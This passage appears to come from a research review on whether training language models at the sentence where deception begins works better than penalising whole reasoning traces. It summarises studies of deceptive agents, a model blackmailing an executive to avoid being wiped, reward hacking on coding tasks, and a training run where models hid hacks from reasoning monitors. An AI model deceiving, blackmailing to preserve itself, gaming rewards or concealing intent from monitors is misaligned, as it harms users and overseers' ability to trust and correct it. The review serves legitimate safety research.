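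Word cues performed close to chance in a new setting, because the vocabulary of a decision depends on the situation. Junctures in the adviser's traces mention commission and risk, while those in Bluff mention lying. The attention features transferred better. They were motivated by a case study in which the model's attention shifted toward the sentences it had just written as it moved from weighing options to choosing one. They predicted honest junctures about as well, at 0.660 to 0.711, so they may mark decisions in general.

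A score of 0.755 is well above chance but too low for choosing training positions. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's deceptive traces, roughly 4% of the tested positions are junctures. At that score, a detector set to catch half of them would typically also flag about 16% of the other positions, so only about one in nine flagged positions would be a juncture. The detector could help choose where to run rollouts, but it could not replace them.

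*AgentDecept* (2026) cautions against reading such scores as a model's beliefs. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the agent had observed, what it represented internally and the context in which it spoke. A signal that separates true from false statements therefore does not necessarily detect deception.

### Changing a few attention heads

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether particular attention heads help produce the deceptive sentence. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and these models have between 784 and 1,920 of them. At each deceptive juncture, the researchers copied some heads' activations from an honest continuation of the same prefix into the deceptive sentence, then measured how much this lowered the sentence's probability per token.

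They selected the heads using Bluff alone and tested them in the other settings. The table gives the percentage reduction in probability. As controls, they changed the same number of randomly chosen heads, or gave the selected heads activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces.

| Model | Heads changed | Bluff | Other settings | Random heads, other settings | Unrelated deceptive activations, other settings |
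|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6 | 52.8 | 12.6 | 18.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5 | 30.7 | 3.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4 | 77.3 | 28.8 | 69.1 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, including in settings that weren't used to choose them. It is less certain how much of the effect depends on honesty. In GPT-OSS-20B, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences worked almost as well as honest ones, so most of its 77.3% reduction may come from disrupting the heads. The evidence that honesty matters is much stronger in the two Qwen models, where the gaps between honest and deceptive activations were about 28 and 34 points.

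A model can reach the same deceptive decision in different words, so a lower probability for one exact sentence does not show that it deceives less. Merrill and Srivastava tested behaviour more directly in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They added an "honest" direction to the selected heads during the first 50 tokens after a prefix, then let the model continue freely. The deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, averaged over ten prefixes from each setting. They describe this drop as a lower bound, since the model could return to deception once they stopped adding the direction.

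Li and colleagues applied a similar push at every layer and kept it on as the agent continued. Their detector selected 264 runs. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. They chose the strength of the push based on its results on the test runs, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones. Both experiments changed the model's activations while it ran, not its weights, so neither shows what training at these points would do.

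### The decision to blackmail

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied blackmail. The model acts as a company's email assistant. In the emails it is given, the new chief technology officer plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him. The researchers couldn't use a game's rules to identify threats, so they had another language model sort the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

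Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. They labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, planning or expressing a wish to survive. They measured a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of outcomes with and without it, which is zero when the two are identical.

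When they replaced a sentence with one of a different meaning, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. But a model often returns to an idea later, so they also calculated importance using only the rollouts in which the idea never reappeared. On this stricter measure, planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to reveal the affair, stood out as important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. Their divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were only two outcomes, each about equally likely.

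The measure partly guarantees the result for planning. A rollout can hardly end in blackmail without a plan to blackmail, so excluding rollouts in which the plan returns also excludes most of those that end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation does not have this problem. The labelling rules counted a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should have made that category look more important. Inserting self-preservation statements into traces also had little effect.

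This result does not rule out a drive for self-preservation in the models. The prompt announces the wipe and tells the assistant to consider what its situation implies for its ability to pursue its goals, so the motive remains even when the sentence about survival is removed. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and not definitive evidence. Still, it is a reason not to choose sentences for training by how alarming they sound. Penalising "My primary goal is survival" might remove the statement without stopping the blackmail, much as correcting the first visible mistake in a solution can miss the token that caused the failure.

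### Refusing a harmful request

The decision to refuse a harmful request can come much earlier than the junctures in the deception study. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled ten continuations after each sentence of a reasoning trace, using prompts where different traces led to different outcomes. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On a request about identity theft, traces that began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might" do it nearly always led to a harmful answer, while traces that began "someone is asking me how" to do it led to refusal in all 15 rollouts. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

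Merrill and Srivastava studied the same Llama model and found that its deceptive junctures came 58% of the way through on average. Where to look therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the model, and a harmful turn does not always come late.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state, to predict whether a model would refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the probe's refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models detect the harm and tend towards refusing, but that something suppresses this tendency at the end.

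The drop probably does not mark a commitment juncture. It falls on the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, which are nearly the same in every response. Such near-certain tokens can hardly change the outcome, so the chance of a harmful answer must already have been high while the refusal score was still high. Consistent with this, when they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. This suggests that the reasoning itself had moved the outcome toward compliance.

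The probe may also be responding to harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. A high score during the reasoning would then mean only that the model was still processing a dangerous topic.

The drop seems to involve parts of the network that affect behaviour. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning, and disabling 3% of the heads cut the success rate of harmful requests to below 10%. Their study is also one of the few here that go beyond locating a turn, because they used the drop to choose training data. They picked the 700 of 40,000 safety examples with the largest gap between the high refusal score and the final one. Training on these lowered the success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests,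 from 32.0% to 5.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training on all 40,000 lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively.

The main comparison does not include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so the gain may come more from safety training in general than from how the examples were selected. The method also selected whole examples rather than specific tokens within them.

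## Training on the harmful turn instead of the whole trajectory

Merrill and Srivastava's search supplies most of what local preference training needs: a prefix, a sentence that made deception much more likely, and dozens of continuations from just before that sentence. The next step would be to train the model to prefer a better sentence at that point. No published experiment appears to have done this for deception, but studies that trained models at particular steps or tokens to prevent other unwanted behaviour, including harmful answers, give some idea of whether it would work.

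### The procedure

1. Sample responses until one ends in a deceptive act, and find the sentence that sharply raised the deception rate.
2. Cut the trace just before that sentence and sample alternative sentences from the same prefix.
3. Run rollouts from each alternative to estimate its deception rate.
4. Pair the original sentence, as rejected, with an alternative that has a much lower rate, as preferred.
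5. Train on the pair with DPO, treating everything before the turn as the prompt.

The loss is the one for single-token pairs, except that each log-probability is now a sum over the tokens of a sentence.

The alternatives need no extra sampling, because the search already ran continuations from just before the turn, and each begins with one. Merrill and Srivastava have released their corpus, and the shares they published imply that it contains about 17,600 deceptive traces with a commitment juncture. The main thing missing is a deception rate for each alternative. Merrill and Srivastava suggest using the junctures differently, by detecting one as it forms, revising that sentence and letting the model continue. That would repair a single response without changing the model.

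### A worked example

Suppose the used-car seller from the first section writes a reasoning trace of 44 sentences, about the average length for GPT-OSS-20B. The deception rate stays at 0.25 for the first 28 sentences. Sentence 29, "I'll steer the conversation away from the brakes", raises it to 0.80. One alternative from the same prefix, "The buyer asked about the brakes, so I need to answer that", lowers the rate to 0.15.

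| | Sentences 1–28 | Original sentence 29 | Alternative sentence 29 | Sentences 30–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate afterwards | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1 by the end |
| Training on the pair | No direct push | Pushes down | Pushes up | No direct push |
| Penalising the whole trace | Pushes down | Pushes down | No direct push | Pushes down |

With 50 rollouts from each sentence, the gap of 0.65 has a standard error of 0.076, so there is little doubt about which sentence is better. Whether the alternative is better than what the model would usually write here is less clear, because its rate is only 0.10 below the 0.25 from the prefix, with a standard error of 0.079. Picking the best of many alternatives also favours lucky estimates. If ten alternatives all had a true rate of 0.20, the lowest of the ten estimates would typically be about 0.11. Fresh rollouts from the chosen sentence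 would give an estimate without this bias.

Training at this point can also reduce deception by less than the gap suggests. Suppose every sentence the model might write here leads to a deception rate of either 0.80 or 0.15. The overall rate from this prefix is 0.25, so the model writes the worse kind of sentence only about 15% of the time. If training divides the odds of the worse kind by 2.7, as in the earlier single-token example, the overall rate falls from 0.25 to 0.19. If the model never wrote the worse kind, the rate would be 0.15.

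Penalising the whole trace also makes 43 other sentences less likely. The 28 sentences before the turn include the accurate review of the car's faults, and three quarters of the rollouts that continue from them are honest. Over the whole trace, the rate of dishonest rollouts rises from 0.25 to 1. Sentence 29, the turn itself, raises it by 0.55, and the 15 later sentences add the other 0.20 by carrying out the plan instead of abandoning it. Of the two methods, only the whole-trace penalty discourages the model from carrying out the plan after the turn; training on the sentence pair does not.

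A compromise is to train on everything from the turn onward. *R³L* (2026) does this for agents that fail at ordinary tasks. It compares a successful and an unsuccessful trajectory that are identical up to a pivotal step, and gives the shared part no weight in the update. The shared part can't be why one trajectory did better, so including it would only add noise.

### Choosing the replacement sentence

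Writing a good replacement by hand, such as a reminder that blackmail is wrong, would be simpler. Macar and colleagues tested such sentences in their blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They chose five influential positions in each trace and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences or suggested other options.

Some of these sentences were off-policy, meaning that the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. They were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For the on-policy versions, Macar and colleagues had the model sample many sentences from the exact prefix and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. The model's own resampled sentences had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100% for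 some targets. Macar and colleagues made all of these edits during generation and did not train any model on them.

A model has no record of who wrote the text in its prefix, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. In the blackmail traces, 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones visibly shifted the plan within the next 128 characters. So the handwritten sentences often changed what the model wrote next without changing what it eventually did. Macar and colleagues observed that models tend to ignore or quickly override a sentence that does not fit.

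This matters for training because a model could learn to write a handwritten sentence and then deceive anyway. Measuring each alternative's deception rate, as in step 3, would reveal this problem before training. DPO also might not make the handwritten sentence more likely, because of likelihood displacement.

Handwritten text can still work well in other settings. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, inserted stock reminders into the reasoning of models responding to harmful requests. They added one whenever the model's uncertainty at the end of a line fell below a threshold, up to a fixed number. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of answers judged safe rose from 45.0% to 90.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The content of the reminder matters. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering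 Steps* (2026) reports that phrases like "Wait, think again", which do not mention safety, rarely redirected harmful reasoning.

A difference between the two settings could explain the conflict. Models have usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a reminder may be enough to trigger the refusal. The blackmail scenario gives the model a goal and a threat, and both remain in the prompt after the inserted sentence. Deception that serves a goal seems closer to the blackmail case, so on-policy replacements may work better for it.

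### The case for training at the turn

The main argument for local training is that it should do less damage to the careful reading and sensible planning that come before a lie. Each training pair also compares two choices from the same prefix, so it gives a much clearer signal than a whole-trace penalty, whose errors cancel only over many samples.

Training on whole responses can also fail to change the token that decides the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop small Brazilian-Portuguese models from complying with harmful requests. Training metrics could look good while compliance stayed the same. The report attributes this to DPO teaching the model to rank two complete responses correctly without changing its first generated token, which in practice decided whether it complied. This supports training directly on the deciding token,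 but the models and dataset were small. Training on a pair of sentences could also fail in the same way if the model learned to rank them without changing which one it writes, so checking whether the behaviour has changed requires new samples from the trained model.

Some evidence also suggests that a small change could be enough. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that minor perturbations can reverse deceptive answers, but also that reasoning text is an unreliable sign of the final decision.

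### The case for penalising the whole trajectory

A model can reach the same deceptive act by many routes. In the worked example, the better sentence still leads to deception 15% of the time. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to remove an idea before the model stopped returning to it. Statements of self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, while plans were harder to eliminate. Training against a plan at one sentence may therefore just lead the model to state it later. A penalty on the outcome, by contrast, applies to every route the model takes in training.

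Many traces also have no turn to train on. Merrill and Srivastava found no juncture in more than half of the deceptive traces from three of their four models. Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how an influence can build up without a turn. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They moved longer and longer pieces of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers from each point. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually, without a spike at any one sentence. A search for sharp turns would find little when a dishonest influence builds up this way.

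Misidentifying the harmful turn matters more when the penalty is concentrated on a few steps. *My FAULT* (2026) has an agent diagnose its own failed attempts at tasks and assigns penalties to individual steps. In 28% of the penalised trajectories, the entire penalty fell on one step. If that step is the wrong one, the update penalises a harmless action and not the real mistake, whereas a penalty on the whole trajectory always includes the harmful turn, however weakly.

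Flat penalties have worked where a program can reliably detect the misconduct. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever it detected cheating. Every penalty size tested brought the cheating rate below 20%, and genuine performance kept improving. For Qwen2.5-7B, larger penalties also reduced cheating on tests outside the training task, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. These results weaken the claim that whole-trajectory penalties necessarily damage useful reasoning, but both whole-trajectory and local penalties could still teach a model to hide its shortcuts.

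Results for deception itself are more modest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trained customer-service agents with fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. In one comparison, a model deceived in 21% of cases before training, 17% to 18% after training aimed at honesty, and 23% to 25% after training aimed at business goals. Most of the deception remained after honesty training, and the study does not show whether training at the turn would remove it.

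### Preferences between whole trajectories

The main 2026 study of whole-trajectory preferences, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues), introduces MOSAIC, a method for training agents that use tools. The agent plans its next action, can write an explicit safety check, and then either acts or refuses. For each training task, the agent produces four complete trajectories, and a judge model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A trajectory earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie. The agent is then trained with GRPO on these points, along with smaller reward terms for correct formatting and length.

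The judge can take into account how early the agent refuses. Suppose a web page contains a malicious instruction. In one trajectory, the agent refuses at once. In the second, it follows the instruction for a few steps and then stops. In the third and fourth, it carries the instruction out, doing more damage in the fourth. If the judge ranks them in that order, they receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Every token in the second trajectory gets +0.4, including those in the steps where the agent obeyed. The update therefore rewards those steps in that trajectory, even though the judge ranked it below the immediate refusal because of them.

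The table shows each score before and after training. The first three rows come from AgentHarm, a set of matched harmful and harmless tasks. The last comes from Agent Security Bench, which tests whether malicious text can hijack an agent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
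| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Attacks in the user's prompt that succeed | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |

Training made Qwen2.5-7B clearly safer. Phi-4 had refused many harmless tasks, and training made it more useful but slightly less safe. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B by scoring each trajectory separately instead of comparing trajectories. This version refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the version trained on comparisons, and its harm score was 0.14 compared with 0.09. They attribute the difference to the judge's ability to distinguish early refusals from late ones when it is given two trajectories together.

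MOSAIC shows that training can make an agent safer without finding the harmful step. Finding the step might still help, since the study did not compare the two approaches on the same trajectories. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) also rewards complete agent trajectories, with separate scores for tool choice, tool inputs, and the safety and helpfulness of the response. It reports better safety than standard training methods.

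### Experiments that train at a harmful step

The closest published test of the proposal is *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which deals with harmful requests to search agents. These agents answer a question by querying a search engine several times. An agent may break a harmful request into innocent-looking queries, then combine the results into an answer that the underlying model would have refused to give. *COMPASS* looks for the step where this begins and trains the agent at that step.

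1. Explore many possible sequences of actions for each harmful request. A separate model rates each intermediate action by how well it disguises and advances the attack, which avoids most of the rollouts.
2. Score the finished answers for harm and pass the scores back to the earlier steps that led to them.
3. In trajectories that ended in harm, find the earliest step whose risk reaches a threshold.
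4. Prompt the original model to identify the danger at that step and write a safer action in the same format.
5. Train with DPO on the safer action against the risky one, with the same history before both.

This is almost the same as the procedure above, but applied to harm instead of deception and to actions instead of sentences. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using 2,000 harmful prompts and 8,000 ordinary questions. They report a good balance between safety and usefulness with much less training data than earlier work.

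The result is encouraging, but it does not isolate the benefit of training at the turn, because Shen and colleagues also built pairs from later risky steps, final answers and suspicious steps in failed attacks. Their seven baselines include filters, untrained agents and agents trained with other methods, but no agent trained on the same trajectories as wholes. The search also selects steps where risk is high, not where it rises sharply, so if a request is dangerous from the outset, the first step can pass the threshold even if the agent's action there changed nothing. The safer actions come from a special prompt that the agent isn't given in use, so they may be less on-policy than sentences resampled from the original prefix.

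Two related methods train at a given point in a conversation without searching for the harmful turn. *MUSE* (2025) applies DPO to a safe and an unsafe reply in the same risky dialogue. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) trains agents on a safe action after the last user message. The same model generates this action from a condensed version of the conversation, in which the harmful goal is easier to recognise. After checking that the action is safe, the method trains the model to produce it from the original conversation. Generating replies from a condensed conversation could also help find honest alternatives when a model rarely writes one on its own.

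Other methods select individual tokens. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing a whole harmful response also penalises the harmless text in it. They suppress only the tokens whose probability the model in training has raised most, relative to a frozen copy. Across five models and seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% under previous methods, and scores on two general benchmarks dropped by at most 1.23 points. But the selection does not measure whether a token made harm more likely. The two models are identical at the start of training, so no token's probability differs between them and the first selection is arbitrary. The method also reweights the tokens of safe responses and penalises large gradients, and these changes may account for much of the gain.

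Training can be limited to certain words as well as to certain positions. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to imitate a version of itself that always refuses, but only on the probabilities of 50 tokens associated with refusal. With 100 harmful prompts, this method cut the average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss in average capability. For Llama-3-8B, the rate barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.5%. The method is possible because refusals use a small set of words. Word cues failed to transfer between Merrill and Srivastava's settings, which suggests that deception has no such vocabulary.

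### Training at a position known in advance

The remaining tests don't need the search because the important position is obvious. Phi-4's developers used preference pairs to discourage the model from inventing answers. They sampled its answers to trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. They preferred a correct answer over a refusal if the model was sometimes right, and a refusal over a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. The pairs contained only the first five tokens of each response, which is usually enough to tell whether the model is starting to answer or to decline.

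Before this training, Phi-4 almost never declined a question it couldn't answer. Afterwards, it declined many more questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that it nearly always got wrong. The developers also fine-tuned the model on complete refusals, so it is unknown how much the five-token pairs contributed. Inventing an answer is closer to dishonesty than a mathematical mistake is, but the choice between inventing and declining comes at the start of the response, so no search is needed to locate it.

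In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first" when they receive a harmful request. The loss covers only the eight tokens of that sentence. They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the 8-billion-parameter one was also trained on ordinary mathematics problems. Training took 4.1 minutes for the smaller model and 1.5 minutes for the larger one, compared with more than seven hours for training on complete refusals. All figures in the table are percentages.

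| | 7B, before | 7B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, StrongReject | 49.2 | 10.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmful responses, BeaverTails | 41.4 | 12.7 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
| Successful attacks, PAIR | 66.3 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
| Accuracy, MATH500 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| Accuracy, GPQA | 54.6 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

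Training on a short handwritten sentence greatly reduced harmful responses, which is the strongest evidence here against requiring replacements to be on-policy. However, it also lowered the 8B model's MATH500 score by 6.4 points, leaving it below both of the methods that trained on longer text. Jeung and colleagues trained the sentence only at the start of the reasoning, but it often appeared in the middle too. The 8B model wrote it an average of 1.7 times per response to StrongReject and more than eight times under PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get past a model's defences.

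Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence often determines whether this 8B model will comply with a harmful request, so the opening is a good place to train it to refuse. But the points where it turns to deception come, on average, more than halfway through a trace, so an opening reminder about honesty might have lost its effect by the time the model decides. It is an open question whether the model would repeat such a reminder when it was about to deceive.

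The clearest comparison between local and whole-response training comes from a much simpler problem. Multilingual models sometimes slip into the wrong language, for example by putting Ukrainian words in a Korean answer. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, find the first token in the wrong language and take the 16 likeliest tokens at that position. They extend each one by three more tokens to check whether it leads to the wrong language, then give it the advantage

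$$A_i = \frac{\pi(t_i)\,(R_i-\mu)}{\sum_j \pi(t_j)\,\lvert R_j-\mu\rvert},$$

where *R* is the token's reward and μ is the average reward weighted by probability. Suppose a wrong-language token has a probability of 0.5, and two good ones have 0.3 and 0.2. With rewards of 0 for the wrong language and 1 for the right one, the advantages are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The good tokens share the gain in proportion to their original probabilities, which helps preserve the model's usual choices. The same formula could use several alternative sentences at a deceptive turn, with one minus each sentence's deception rate as its reward.

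Choo and colleagues trained four models in four languages. English words counted as errors in the strict test but not in the main test.

| Training | Responses without errors | Accuracy on other tasks | Responses without errors, strict | Accuracy on other tasks, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| Whole-response DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
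| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

TLPO corrected more errors than DPO and did less damage to other abilities, as expected from the argument for local training. The strict test shows that local training can still hurt performance when it suppresses useful behaviour, in this case the use of English, which models often rely on for technical terms and reasoning.

The effect also spread to tokens that received no training signal. In a separate experiment with 100 prompts, Choo and colleagues updated the eight most likely tokens at each position, three of which led to the wrong language. The probabilities of those three fell, as did those of seven other wrong-language tokens outside the trained set. Choo and colleagues suggest that the model has components specific to each language, so suppressing some of a language's tokens weakens the rest.

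Training at deceptive turns would need to generalise similarly, because a model can express the same decision in many ways. Merrill and Srivastava found attention heads that matter across several settings, which hints that this might happen. But deceptive turns are harder to find than characters in the wrong script, which are errors in themselves and which a program can recognise immediately. A deceptive turn may consist of ordinary words, and finding it takes hundreds of rollouts. Choo and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, where errors are often spread through the response.

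## When training changes the words but not the decision

The main objection to training on pivotal sentences is that such a sentence may only reflect a decision that the model reaches by other means. Training would then remove the sentence without changing the decision. The used-car seller from the earlier example would stop writing "I'll steer the conversation away from the brakes" but still do it. The buyer would be no better off, and the deception would be harder to spot in the reasoning trace.

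No published experiment appears to have tested this for deceptive turns. The closest training evidence concerns reward hacking. Some experiments below separate a model's reasoning or stated choice from its final action, but none of them involved training the model.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to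 36.4%.

A rising silent share does not by itself show that a model has learned to hide anything, because the share would also rise if the penalty removed most of the open hacks and left the silent ones alone. That would explain a rise from 11.2% to 36.4% only if the total number of hacks fell by about 69%, but the signs of hacking increased. If those signs are proportional to the number of hacks, the totals changed roughly as follows.

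| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Openly discussed hacks | 89 | 80 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth. The model's use of hacking vocabulary fell much more than the number of open hacks, so it probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such wording. But the comparison Cheng quotes does not cover the amount of hacking, so the 26% rise may have come from reinforcement learning in general. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports anecdotally that agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as training was scaled up. It also found that light pressure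 on the reasoning helped, but too much led agents to hide their intent and keep hacking.

Penalising or grading the reasoning does not always have a visible effect. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes similar accidents and reports no clear reduction in how well a monitor can detect misconduct by reading the reasoning, though harder-to-measure effects remain possible. In its review of that post, Redwood Research agrees that the evidence rules out a huge, obvious effect. But it argues that the reasoning could have influenced the grader enough to do substantial damage, yet too little for OpenAI's tests to detect.

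### How a penalty at one branch point differs

Google's accident resembles the proposed training at deceptive turns because both put pressure on the text of the reasoning. A model can respond by changing that text while the task still gives it a reason to misbehave.

A penalty on openly discussed hacks applies only when the model writes about the hack. Suppose a hack earns 1 point, discussing it openly loses 0.5 points, and an honest attempt earns 1 point but succeeds 30% of the time. A silent hack then earns 1 point, an open hack 0.5, and an honest attempt 0.3 on average, so reinforcement learning favours the silent hack.

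A preference pair at a branch point depends on what the model does after each sentence. If the seller replaced its plan with "I'll focus on the car's excellent mileage" but hid the faulty brakes just as often, rollouts would give both sentences the same deception rate. The procedure in the previous section would therefore not accept the new sentence as preferred, however innocent it sounds. These pairs also don't reward the model for completing a deceptive sale.

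This protection can disappear later in training. If a developer trains on the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning that rewards sales, the incentive to deceive returns, and the model may find a way to deceive that the pairs did not cover. Repeating the search may not reveal it, because the search finds only traces with a sharp turn. If the outcome judge reads the reasoning and labels a trajectory as honest because the plan to deceive is missing, the pairs will teach the model to leave out the plan.

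### Choosing harm and carrying it out

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate what a model chooses from what it then does. Write *w* for the probability that the model chooses harm, *q*₁ for the probability that it acts harmfully after choosing harm, and *q*₀ for the probability that it acts harmfully after choosing to refuse. The overall probability is

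$$P(\text{harmful action}) = w\,q_1 + (1-w)\,q_0.$$

Jaipersaud and Creager measured these rates in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 252 conflicts in which the model can preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model first gives a one-token answer that stands for harm or refusal. It is then told to act and must make a single tool call, which either carries out the harm or declines it. The researchers inserted each answer themselves and sampled the next tool call, so they could measure what the model does even after an answer it would rarely give.

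The model acted harmfully 98.1% of the time after an inserted harmful answer and 3.4% of the time after an inserted refusal. These two rates varied little between conflicts, so nearly all the variation in harmful actions came from how often the model chose harm.

The table shows what would happen if training cut the harmful choice from 60% to 10%. The top row uses the measured follow-through rates, and the other two use invented ones.

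| | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Harmful actions before | Harmful actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rates stay fixed | 0.981 | 0.034 | 60% | 13% |
| Choice and action are weakly linked | 0.70 | 0.45 | 60% | 48% |
| Training weakens the link | 0.981 | 0.034, rising to 0.50 | 60% | 55% |

At the measured rates, changing the choice removes most of the harm. Training that changes only the choice token could not reduce harmful actions below 3.4%, the rate that would remain if the model never chose harm. When choice and action are weakly linked, the same training removes much less of the harm because the model often acts harmfully after choosing to refuse.

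The bottom row shows the case raised in the objection. The trained model answers "refuse" 90% of the time but still acts harmfully 55% of the time. If *q*₀ rose to 0.56, training would have no effect on behaviour.

The measurements make a weak link between the model's stated choice and its action implausible for this model in this setup. Jaipersaud and Creager kept the model's weights fixed, so the measurements cannot show whether training would weaken the link. Their setup also makes a strong link likely, because the model acts immediately after answering and chooses between the same two options. A seller that reasons for another 15 sentences before replying has many more chances to depart from its stated choice.

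### What fixing a sentence can show

The main reply to the objection is that rollouts measure a sentence's effect on the action, not how well the sentence describes that action. A model computes each new token from its weights and the preceding text. As Jaipersaud and Creager point out, inserting a token therefore has the same effect as sampling it. For the same reason, two rollouts from one prefix can end differently only if the model samples different tokens after it.

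This rules out the simplest version of the objection. If the model had already settled on deception before writing a sentence, the deception rate would already be close to 1, and the sentence could hardly raise it. A sentence that raises the rate from 0.25 to 0.80 therefore makes deception much more likely and influences the text that follows, rather than only reporting a decision already made.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, provide direct evidence that written reasoning can change an outcome. They asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item, such as Einstein, that the models almost always included (in more than 99% of responses on average). When the researchers began the reasoning trace with a reason to leave that item out, its frequency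 fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

Hao and colleagues wrote the inserted text by hand, whereas handwritten sentences had almost no effect on blackmail in Macar and colleagues' tests. The list task is much easier to redirect because the inserted text specifies exactly what to leave out and nothing in the prompt gives the model a reason to include it.

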